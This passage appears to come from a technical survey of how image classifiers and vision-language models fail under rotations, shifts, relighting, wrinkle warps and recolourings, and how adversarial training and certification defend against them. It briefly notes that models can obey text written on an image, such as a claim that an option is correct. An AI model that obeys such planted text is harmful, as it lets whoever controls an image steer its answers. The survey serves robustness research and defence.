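| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Scaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Scaling with padding | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |

The last column is a very small worst-case search, in which an attacker could try all eight shifts and keep one that works. If each shift had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of images would have at least one changed answer. The actual figure is 16.8%, so the changes occur repeatedly on the same images. But the search doesn't include combined rotations and shifts, which fooled ordinary classifiers far more often than either change alone.

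As with ordinary classifiers, most of these flips cancel out in average accuracy. In one set of images, shifts turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right in 27,944 trials, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Rotations lowered it by 1.8 points. The model failed on 4.0% of the shifted versions and 9.1% of the rotated versions of questions it had first answered correctly.

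The paper also gives a larger figure of 37.6% for images with at least one changed answer under any of the changes. That total includes text written on the picture, such as a statement that a particular option is correct. The model can read such text as an instruction, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity to movement.

Geometric changes moved the model's embeddings by less than a tenth of the typical distance between unrelated images. Such a small shift was enough to flip some answers, so the model was probably close to undecided on those questions. In a separate test with questions about whether an object is present, the changes made the model more likely to answer "no". This removed some false reports of objects but also made the model miss real ones.

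### Position, size and background

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, gave 21 models the simpler tasks of naming an object from 90 classes or an arrow's direction from eight. They varied the target's position, size, orientation and background, producing about 428,000 images. These variations were also preset, and the study did not search for the worst one.

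GPT-4o had the highest accuracy. When the target's position varied, it named 31.5% of the objects and 78.2% of the directions correctly. One version of LLaVA-1.6, an open model, got 1.7% and 19.0% right. Guessing would give about 1.1% and 12.5%. LLaVA's accuracy fell as objects shrank, then levelled off at a low value when they filled only about 1% of the picture. Several models also did better near the edges than in the middle. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, named 35.9% of arrow directions correctly near the edges and 27.2% in the middle.

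Low accuracy is not the same as sensitivity to change, and the robustness scores in this study are difficult to interpret. They rest partly on

C = 1 − (standard deviation of the model's score across the variations)

A model that is always wrong has a standard deviation of zero, so it gets a perfect robustness score (C). Phi-3-Vision named only 1.8% of objects correctly across orientations but had a robustness score of 100. The published robustness scores of Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D are identical in seven of eight conditions, although Molmo was far more accurate, which suggests a copying error.

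To find where information gets lost, Fan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the arrow's direction from the embeddings. For LLaVA-1.5, these classifiers were right 82.6% of the time before the projector and 11.7% after it. Fan and colleagues conclude that the projector irrecoverably destroys information. But LLaVA-1.5's own answers were right more than 11.7% of the time, so some of the information must survive in a form a linear classifier can't read. For Qwen2-VL, the classifiers predicted every direction correctly both before and after the projector, but the full model named only about 40% of them correctly, so its language model evidently fails to use information it receives.

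### Encoders under ordinary edits

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders directly on images altered by nine common edits, including brightness changes, contrast changes and elastic warps. For each edit, they computed the embeddings at several strengths and found the smallest ball that contains them all. The ball's radius depends on the most extreme embeddings, so it is closer to a worst-case test than an average would be, although each edit has only one adjustable strength.

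CLIP's vision transformers had smaller radii than its convolutional networks of similar size under every edit. Even so, Liu, Jiang and colleagues consider the encoders generally not robust. The edits also affected the final labels. A blur resembling frosted glass cut a zero-shot ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%.

Warps also do more damage than simple colour changes when neither is optimised. In *B-AVIBench* (2024), elastic warps lowered the scores of 14 open vision-language models by an average of 18%, the largest effect of any corruption tested, while changes in saturation and brightness were among the least harmful. These results do not show that the models can withstand optimised recolourings, which are very effective against ordinary classifiers.

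Moving the camera changes an image in ways that rotating or shifting a flat image can't reproduce. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) searches for camera positions where a slight movement causes an unusually large change in the embedding. On photographs of everyday objects, CLIP was right 78.6% of the time from stable views and 68.5% from unusual views, such as an upside-down object. It was right 48.4% of the time from accidental views, which hide an object's shape, as when a camera sees a painting edge-on. People may fail on such pictures too, so the 48.4% is poor evidence of a fault in the model.

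Nine encoders had fairly similar sets of accidental views but very different sets of unusual ones, whose overlap averaged 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A viewpoint that disrupts one encoder therefore often leaves another unaffected, so an attacker would probably have to search separately for each.

### Searching for the worst lighting

Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe the lighting of a scene with three lamps. Each lamp has a horizontal and a vertical position, a brightness I and a radius r, so the attacker chooses 12 numbers. The light at point z is

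F(z) = Σ Iᵢ exp(−‖z − cᵢ‖² / 2rᵢ²)

where cᵢ is the centre of lamp i. At a distance r from its centre, a lamp provides about 61% of its peak light. IC-Light, a diffusion model made for relighting photographs, then redraws the picture under these lamps.

The attack treats IC-Light as non-differentiable, so it searches without gradients. It draws 20 lighting settings from a bell-shaped distribution, relights the photograph with each and checks how well each result misleads CLIP. It then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best settings and repeats this up to 200 times, producing up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. A penalty based on LPIPS discourages large visible changes, and another keeps the lamps apart.

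In the test, the encoders classified 300 photographs from 30 classes, with 80 possible labels. B, L and G stand for increasingly large vision transformers.

| Encoder | Unaltered | Random lighting | Optimised lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

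A good result under random changes can be misleading. EVA-CLIP lost only five points under random lighting but 14 when the attacker searched for lighting that would fool it. The other three encoders lost 1.6 to 2 times as many points under the search as under random lighting.

Some of the damage may come from IC-Light, which redraws the whole photograph and can alter details as well as the light. Having it redraw each photograph under neutral lighting would separate the effect of redrawing from the effect of the lighting. The optimised images also look less natural than the originals. On a four-point scale, GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 and the optimised images between 2.11 and 2.17. These scores don't show whether people would still recognise every object.

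The relit images also misled full vision-language models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues gave images optimised against an encoder to models that use that encoder. GPT-4 judged whether the models answered questions about the images correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | Random lighting | Optimised lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 59% | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 50% | 43% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 40% | 19% |
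| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 54% | 51% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 57% | 44% |

BLIP-2 lost three points under random lighting but 21 under optimised lighting. The attacker optimised the lighting to make the encoder give a wrong label, not to make the complete model give a wrong answer. A search against the complete model could therefore find lighting that causes more wrong answers.

### Wrinkles

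Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, designed a warp that makes a picture look as if someone had printed it on creased paper or cloth. They build an imaginary height map z(u, v) from ripples around randomly placed centres. At distance d from its centre, a ripple has the height

a φ(d) e^(−λd)

where a sets its strength, φ is a wave and λ controls how quickly the ripple fades. The height map combines large, medium and small wrinkles. The attack then displaces each point in proportion to the slope of the map:

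(γ_u ∂z/∂u, γ_v ∂z/∂v)

If γ_u and γ_v are equal, this flow field is the gradient of a single function, so it can stretch and squeeze the image but can't turn any small part of it. A rotation turns every part without stretching it. A model's resistance to wrinkles would therefore be weak evidence of its resistance to rotations, and vice versa.

The attack warps the picture, then brightens or darkens it according to the height map to mimic light falling on a creased surface. The shading makes the attack more realistic, but its success can't be credited to the warp alone.

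A genetic algorithm chooses the ripples' strength, frequency and other parameters. Each candidate scores between 0 and 1 if the classifier's label stays the same, and 1 plus a bonus for similarity to the original photograph if the label changes. Any successful candidate therefore beats any failed one, and among successful candidates the search favours the least visible change. Because the ripple centres are random, the same parameters can fool a model on one draw and fail on the next, so the search also benefits from lucky draws.

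Hu, Sun and colleagues used the same design as the lighting study, with 300 photographs and the same four CLIP-type encoders, and also tested transfer to captioning and question answering. They report that wrinkles lowered the vision-language models' scores more than optimised lighting did. Each attack had its own limits, so a wider range of lamp positions or a tighter limit on the wrinkles could reverse this ranking. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) extends the search to three-dimensional changes and uses the resulting images as a question-answering benchmark. It also warns that such changes may severely reduce performance across tasks.

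### Does scale help?

Comparisons within a family of models disagree. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that larger models are more accurate but no more stable:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
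| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The last column again includes text written on the image. Larger models may be better at reading that text and more likely to follow it, which would raise their flip rate without making them more sensitive to rotation. For Gemma-3, the share of answers changed by misleading text rose from 20.3% in the smaller model to 31.6% in the larger one. The flip rate of the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model is also hard to interpret, because its accuracy of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that makes little use of the picture will rarely change its answer when the picture changes.

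Fan and colleagues conclude the opposite, that larger models in the same family are more stable. Llama 3.2's robustness score for recognising objects at varying positions rose from 92.5 in the 11-billion-parameter version to 97.5 in the 90-billion-parameter version. Its accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 6.3%, so the higher score mostly means that the larger model fails more consistently.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models. Their attacks included noise, geometric masks laid over the picture, common corruptions and changes of artistic style, but no optimised warps or recolourings. The success rate leaves out images that a model misclassified from the start. Averaged over all the attacks, it followed the trend

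success rate in % = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula predicts a rate of about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion, a drop of only 13 points for an 18,000-fold increase in data. When model size was considered alone, a tenfold increase was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. But larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so neither trend separates the effect of model size from that of data.

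Individual models depart widely from the trend. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate of all, 10.3%, although the formula predicts about 30% for its 142 million training images. SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to its carefully selected training images. Among CLIP models of the same design, however, more training data almost always lowered the rate.

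The lighting study also suggests that training matters independently of size. OpenAI's CLIP and Meta-CLIP used vision transformers of the same size, but under optimised lighting OpenAI's version lost 42 points and Meta's lost 34. EVA-CLIP, the largest encoder, did best by a wide margin, but it also had a different training recipe, so its size may not be the reason.

A newer training recipe can also help with other difficult images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on pictures with misleading text, photographs selected because they fool a ResNet-50, and generated scenes such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. Models from the SigLIP2 family did best overall. CLIP models adversarially trained against pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP on some of these sets. None of the sets tests a warp or recolouring of a given photograph.

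### Newer commercial models

Tests of commercial models that use only structured image changes are harder to find than other kinds of attack. Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that images altered with a diffusion model fooled GPT-5 and Grok-4. Their attack is not confined to a warp, a recolouring or a change of lighting, so the result does not show how often a rotation would mislead either model.

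The failure rates of LLaVA or Qwen3-VL can't replace that measurement, because even open models with similar designs differ greatly. The measurement would be simple, since the worst-of-ten test for rotations and shifts needs only 10,000 queries for 1,000 images.

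## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others. A network trained against small pixel-wise perturbations also withstands many recolourings, but one trained against recolourings still fails against almost all pixel-wise attacks. Pixel-wise training does little or nothing against rotations and shifts, so a network needs rotated and shifted training images to withstand them. Rotations have so few parameters that a program can sometimes prove that no angle within a range will fool the network.

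### Training on rotated images

Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of training on rotations and shifts. Random augmentation applies one random rotation and shift to each training image. Worst-of-ten training tries ten random combinations on each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This approximates the inner maximisation of adversarial training without gradients, which are unreliable for rotations. It needs ten forward passes for each update instead of one, so training takes about six times as long.

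They also tried voting. A trained network labels several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under a grid search over rotations and shifts.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
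| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |
| Pixel-wise adversarial | 80.2% | 6.0% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation provides most of the benefit. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy under grid search by only 1.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 10 points. Worst-of-ten training raises accuracy under grid search by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Grid search still fools the worst-of-ten network on 31% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly, compared with 59% for the standard network.

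The 10-point loss is odd because worst-of-ten training draws from the same range of rotations and shifts. The augmented network may have adapted to rotated pictures with black corners. It classified 68.6% of randomly transformed photographs correctly, compared with 66.0% of unaltered ones, and voting, which runs it on transformed copies, raised its clean accuracy to 72.4%. This explanation doesn't account for why worst-of-ten training avoided the problem.

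Voting works poorly without suitable training. It raised the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under grid search only from 2.8% to 7.9%, and it lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%. On MNIST, it lowered the standard network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

### Why pixel-wise training can make shifts worse

Under grid search, the pixel-wise adversarial network did slightly better than the standard one on CIFAR-10 but far worse on MNIST, where its accuracy was 1.2%, compared with 26.0%. Shifts account for most of the gap on MNIST. Under the worst shift alone, the adversarial network's accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard network. Under the worst rotation alone, the two were almost equal, at 72.0% and 71.0%.

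Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that a conflict between robustness to pixel-wise noise and robustness to shifts is unavoidable in a simplified task with two labels. Each "image" is a grid with one pixel that indicates the label strongly and many others that each indicate it weakly. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel withstands pixel-wise noise, because a small change can't reverse a strong signal. But a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions, where the classifier can't tell it from its neighbours. A classifier that ignores those positions and adds up the weak pixels withstands shifts, but an attacker can mislead it by changing many weak pixels slightly.

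This argument predicts the MNIST result. It may apply less to photographs, because an object keeps its shape when it moves and a network could learn to recognise it in its new position.

### Colours, pixels and warps

Laidlaw and Feizi trained small ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10, each against a different attack, and tested every network against every attack. The attacks were ReColorAdv's recolourings, stAdv's warps, and pixel-wise perturbations with an l∞ limit of 8/255. Laidlaw and Feizi also tested a larger network trained with TRADES, a form of pixel-wise adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

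| Trained against | Clean | Recolouring | Pixel-wise | Warp | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Pixel-wise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Warp | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three combined | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Pixel-wise, TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

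Training against pixel-wise attacks gave 50.6% accuracy against recolouring, more than training against recolouring itself did. Training against recolouring gave only 5.7% accuracy against pixel-wise attacks. Training against warps helped little against anything except warps.

A possible reason is that pixel-wise training shrinks the whole adversarial gradient g. The projection Pg of g onto a family's tangent space is never longer than g, so the network gains some protection against every family at once. Recolouring training only has to shrink the projection onto the tangent space of recolourings, and can leave the rest of g as large as before.

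This protection should fade as structured changes get larger, because pixel-wise training covers only small changes. The results roughly match this prediction. Pixel-wise training helps most against recolourings, less against warps, and hardly at all against large rotations. Warps can change pixels near edges by far more than 8/255.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) found the same asymmetry in two other experiments in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, using a larger ResNet-50 and AutoAttack, a stronger set of pixel-wise attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against l∞ attacks had 54.5% accuracy against recolouring, while the network trained against recolouring had 8.5% against l∞ attacks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 37.5% and 0.2%.

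Zhang and Wang tested free warps that move each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels. A network trained against pixel-wise attacks had 45.6% accuracy under these warps, and one trained against the warps had 18.7% under pixel-wise attacks. An undefended network had almost none under either. They conclude that the two kinds of attack overlap, while Engstrom and colleagues describe pixel-wise and spatial robustness as largely independent. Each conclusion fits the experiments behind it, because a 0.3-pixel warp is much closer to a pixel-wise perturbation than a 30-degree rotation is.

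### Attacks that combine several changes

An attacker can combine two kinds of change, and Laidlaw and Feizi prove that this can produce images that neither kind can produce alone. In their theorem, the attacker first multiplies every pixel of a greyscale image by the same factor, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, then changes each pixel separately by up to ε₁, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. The combination can always produce such images if at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

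For example, suppose ε₁ is 0.03, ε₂ is 0.1 and the image has two pixels, both 0.5. Darkening by 10% gives (0.45, 0.45), and raising the first pixel by 0.03 gives (0.48, 0.45). Neither attack alone can produce this image, because the second pixel has changed by 0.05, which is more than ε₁ allows, and a brightness change would have kept the two pixels equal.

The experiment shows that the new images can fool a network, which the theorem does not establish. The TRADES network kept 59.2% accuracy against recolouring, 53.6% against pixel-wise attacks and 26.6% against warps, but only 5.7% when the attacker used all three on the same image. Engstrom and colleagues also found that when an attacker combines pixel-wise perturbations with rotations, the reductions in accuracy roughly add up.

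Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on the combined attack, but it had only 3.6% accuracy against the combination and was much weaker against each single attack than the network trained for that attack. Half of its training images were unaltered, and its accuracy on clean images was high, at 88.9%. The small network may have learned the unaltered images and largely failed to learn the attacked ones.

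Zhang and Wang had more success with a larger network and a combination of pixel-wise changes and small warps. Their method updates the warp, recomputes the image and then updates the pixels, so that each change takes account of the other. A network trained this way had 92.1% accuracy on clean images and 53.1% against the combined attack, where similar pixel-wise training gave 35.8% and warp training 30.5%. But the main results overstate the network's robustness, because the tests used only 20 gradient steps. When a pixel-wise attack took 100 steps, its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%.

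### Limiting the visible change instead of the pixels

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to avoid choosing families of image changes. In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may change the original image x into any image x̃ whose LPIPS distance from x is below a set limit ε. This distance is ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖, where φ(x) lists the network features that LPIPS compares, scaled to comparable sizes.

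The best small step under this limit is a multiple of (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where J is now the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels. The step is largest in directions that raise the loss but hardly change the features. Computing the inverse exactly would be too slow, so the attack approximates it. Training uses another attack that needs less computation and adds a penalty to the loss when the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit.

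They justify choosing LPIPS with a study of about 14,000 judgements, in which people saw two images in quick succession and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94).

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10. An image counts in the third column only if the network classifies it correctly under each of four separate attacks: l∞, l₂, warps and recolourings. The last column uses the paper's strongest perceptual attack.

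| Trained against | Clean | Withstands all four attacks | Withstands perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ perturbations | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| The most damaging of the four | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual changes, own features | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual changes, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training did at least as well as training on the four attacks, without using any of them. The version with AlexNet features beat warp training against warps, with 64.5% accuracy to 53.9%. On ImageNet-100, the better version withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images. The best alternative tested, l₂ training, did so on 12.3%.

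However, the perceptually trained network had 72.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 2.4%, so the network learned to resist several known attacks but not the full set of changes that its training was meant to cover.

### Training on chains of everyday edits

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combine larger, simpler changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, with or without an l∞ perturbation. The attacker applies them one after another, and the order affects the result. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, and the attacker adds 0.3 to brighten it and multiplies by 0.5 to reduce contrast. If brightening comes first, the value is capped at the maximum of 1 and then halved to 0.5, whereas the reverse order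 gives 0.4 and then 0.7.

The attack therefore searches for the order of the edits as well as the strength of each one. It keeps a table of weights with one row for each place in the sequence and one column for each edit. At each place, it blends the results of all the edits by weight, so the loss is differentiable with respect to the weights. After each gradient step, it rescales the table so that every row and column sums to 1, then picks the best assignment of edits to places.

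To train against this attack, Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that were already robust to l∞ perturbations, because training from scratch was unstable. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 networks when the attack also chooses the order:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | Five edits | Five edits and l∞ | ImageNet, clean | Five edits | Five edits and l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
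| Pixel-wise | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 17.5% | 2.5% | – | – | – |
| Composite | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Composite training helps a great deal against the edits it includes. But pixel-wise training made networks more vulnerable to the five edits than standard training did, and perceptual training made them more vulnerable still. Part of the gap between the pixel-wise and standard networks comes from the pixel-wise networks' lower accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a hue attack alone reduced accuracy to 50.9% for the standard network and 38.1% for the pixel-wise one, which is 67% and 61% of their clean accuracy. With all five edits, those shares fell to about 28% and 14%, so the pixel-wise network also loses proportionally more accuracy as edits are combined.

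The accuracies against the five edits are probably too high for every network, because the attack searches for the worst angle with ten gradient steps, and gradient search often misses the most harmful rotations. Trying a grid of angles would be a better test.

Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for pixel-wise robustness. The ranking under AutoAttack had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 with rankings under the group's composite attacks. This is weak evidence because there were only ten networks, all from the top of the leaderboard, where pixel-wise robustness varies little. A network's place on such a leaderboard is still little help in predicting how it will handle rotated or recoloured photographs.

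### Attacks that the defender has not seen

All these methods let the defender choose what to train on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, whose attacks are reserved for testing. The six attacks are elastic warps, adversarial fog, adversarial snow, a textured noise pattern, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and pixel changes under a limit on their total size.

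A weak attack makes any defence look good, so the benchmark compares each network with one trained against the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies that training against A achieves)

A score of 100 means the network does as well as it would if its designers had known about the attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

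An undefended ResNet-50 had an overall score of 14.0 against unforeseen attacks. Training with an l∞ limit of 4/255 raised this to 42.3. Increasing the limit to 16/255 lowered it to 37.5, although the score against l∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1. Someone who tested only l∞ attacks would have concluded that the larger limit made the network more robust.

Training with an l₂ limit did better, scoring 50.7, though clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training on both l∞ and l₂ attacks scored 50.9 but took twice the computation. Some methods that don't use adversarial examples also helped a little. AugMix, which mixes several random edits of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

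Testing only with small changes can hide these failures. An l₂-trained network seemed to resist small elastic warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that little of its robustness had carried over. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training on elastic warps can reduce robustness to other changes, and recommends testing several kinds of change over a wide range of sizes.

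A revised version of the benchmark, described in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), includes nineteen attacks outside the usual norm limits, eighteen of them new. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* compares defences on the new attacks and finds many techniques that improve robustness to unforeseen changes.

### Proving that no rotation works

Even a full grid search can miss a harmful angle between two grid points. A certificate, or proof of robustness, covers every angle in a range. Certification is much easier when an attack has few parameters, because a program can split the range into small pieces and check each one. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way can be covered by 60 one-degree intervals. Splitting the range of each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image in two would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so proofs for pixel-wise attacks cannot use this method.

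The simplest certificates use interval bounds. The program finds each pixel's lowest and highest possible values as the angle varies within one piece, then passes these bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no angle in that piece can make the network misclassify the image.

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore that all pixels depend on the same angle. Suppose that as an angle θ goes from −1 to 1, one pixel has the value 0.5 + 0.1θ and another 0.5 − 0.1θ. Each lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so interval bounds allow their sum to be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, although it is always 1. Pixel combinations that no rotation produces may then prevent the program from proving that an image is safe.

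Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, use linear bounds instead, in a system called DeepG. Each pixel's value must lie between two straight lines that depend on the angle, which keeps track of how pixels change together. To find the lower line, the program:

1. Rotates the image by several sample angles and fits a line just below the resulting pixel values.
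2. Computes a limit 𝓛 on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Divides the range into short intervals of width w. If the gap at the middle of an interval is r, it is at least r − 𝓛w/2 anywhere in that interval.
4. Lowers the line until this guarantee is never negative.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's slow solvers with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, certified the same 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but took under 8 seconds an image, compared with about 40 minutes for DeepG on an ordinary processor.

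The interval method is still useful because its bounds take so little compute that a program can check a huge number of tiny pieces. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on this. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, the interval method and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of CIFAR-10 images on a network trained for interval bounds. On a network without such training, the interval method never certified more than 23%, however small the pieces, while Super-DeepG reached 65%.

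### Proofs by voting

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness by voting over transformed copies of an image. The smoothed classifier in *TSS* (2020) returns the label the original network would give most often if the transformation's parameter were chosen at random. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the parameter can't change the result.

Brightness gives a simple case. Suppose the program adds a random amount of brightness from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. As long as no pixel values are clipped, an attacker who changes the brightness by less than

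(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can't change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed range is about 0.13 in either direction.

This works because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to a single one. Two rotations of a real image don't combine exactly into one, since each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so a proof also has to bound the resulting error. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) still certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

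| Method | Images and rotation range | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% |
| Interval bounds | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet, ±5° | – | 18% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet, ±30° | – | 30.4% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes. The three results for Super-DeepG come from only 100 test images each, so the 65% could easily be off by several points. The interval result covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

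Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst rotation, because a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful rotation exists. Grid search gives an upper limit, because it tests only some rotations. The worst-of-ten ImageNet network kept 61.1% accuracy under the worst rotation in the grid, about twice the certified figure for smoothing. The two figures come from different networks, but they suggest how large the gap between the limits can be.

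The guarantees also differ in what they cover and how certain they are. Linear and interval bounds are certain for the network itself, but only for the exact mathematical rotation in the proof, including how it blends pixels and fills the corners. Smoothing's guarantee applies to the voting classifier, which needs many predictions for each image. Because a program can only estimate the vote from samples, this guarantee holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing for that reason in their own application, detecting runways for landing aircraft.

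Combining transformations quickly removes the advantage of having few parameters. DeepG's bounds work for any combination in principle, but Cohen and colleagues tested one transformation at a time. They certified MNIST shifts of up to one pixel by dividing that range into 100 squares, each 0.2 pixels wide, and checking each one. At that resolution, the range Engstrom and colleagues searched on MNIST, with shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, would need 30 × 30 × 60 = 54,000 pieces. If each piece took as long as in the separate tests, one small image would take roughly 6 to 12 minutes. Adding a hue shift in 20 steps would increase that to at least two hours.

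## Does training on structured examples improve ordinary accuracy?

Training on structured adversarial examples sometimes raises accuracy on unaltered images, but usually not by much. Luo and colleagues designed their warps and recolourings for this purpose, but beat their best baselines by only 0.04 to 0.19 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Other experiments have found gains of one to three points. Searching for harmful changes seems to help most when those changes are rare in ordinary training data.

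### Why hard but plausible images might help

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images, such as flipped or cropped ones. Most methods choose the alterations at random. This works for a rotation, which has one parameter, but a free warp of a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048. To first order, a typical random warp changes the loss by about 1/√2048, or 1/45, as much as the most damaging warp of the same length. Training on random warps therefore teaches a network little about the most damaging directions. The gap is smaller for smooth warps, which have fewer effective parameters.

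Pixel-wise adversarial training finds damaging changes, but the resulting images look unnatural. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the network wastes part of its capacity learning to handle changes that may never occur in real photographs. Structured examples should avoid both problems, because the gradient is used to choose a damaging change from a family of plausible ones.

The rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues partly support this idea. On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training avoided the large loss of clean accuracy caused by training on random rotations and shifts, but it produced no real gain over ordinary training.

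### Training from scratch

Luo and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with unusually wide layers, for 200 passes over each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes. STL-10 has larger images in ten classes, with only 5,000 labelled training images.

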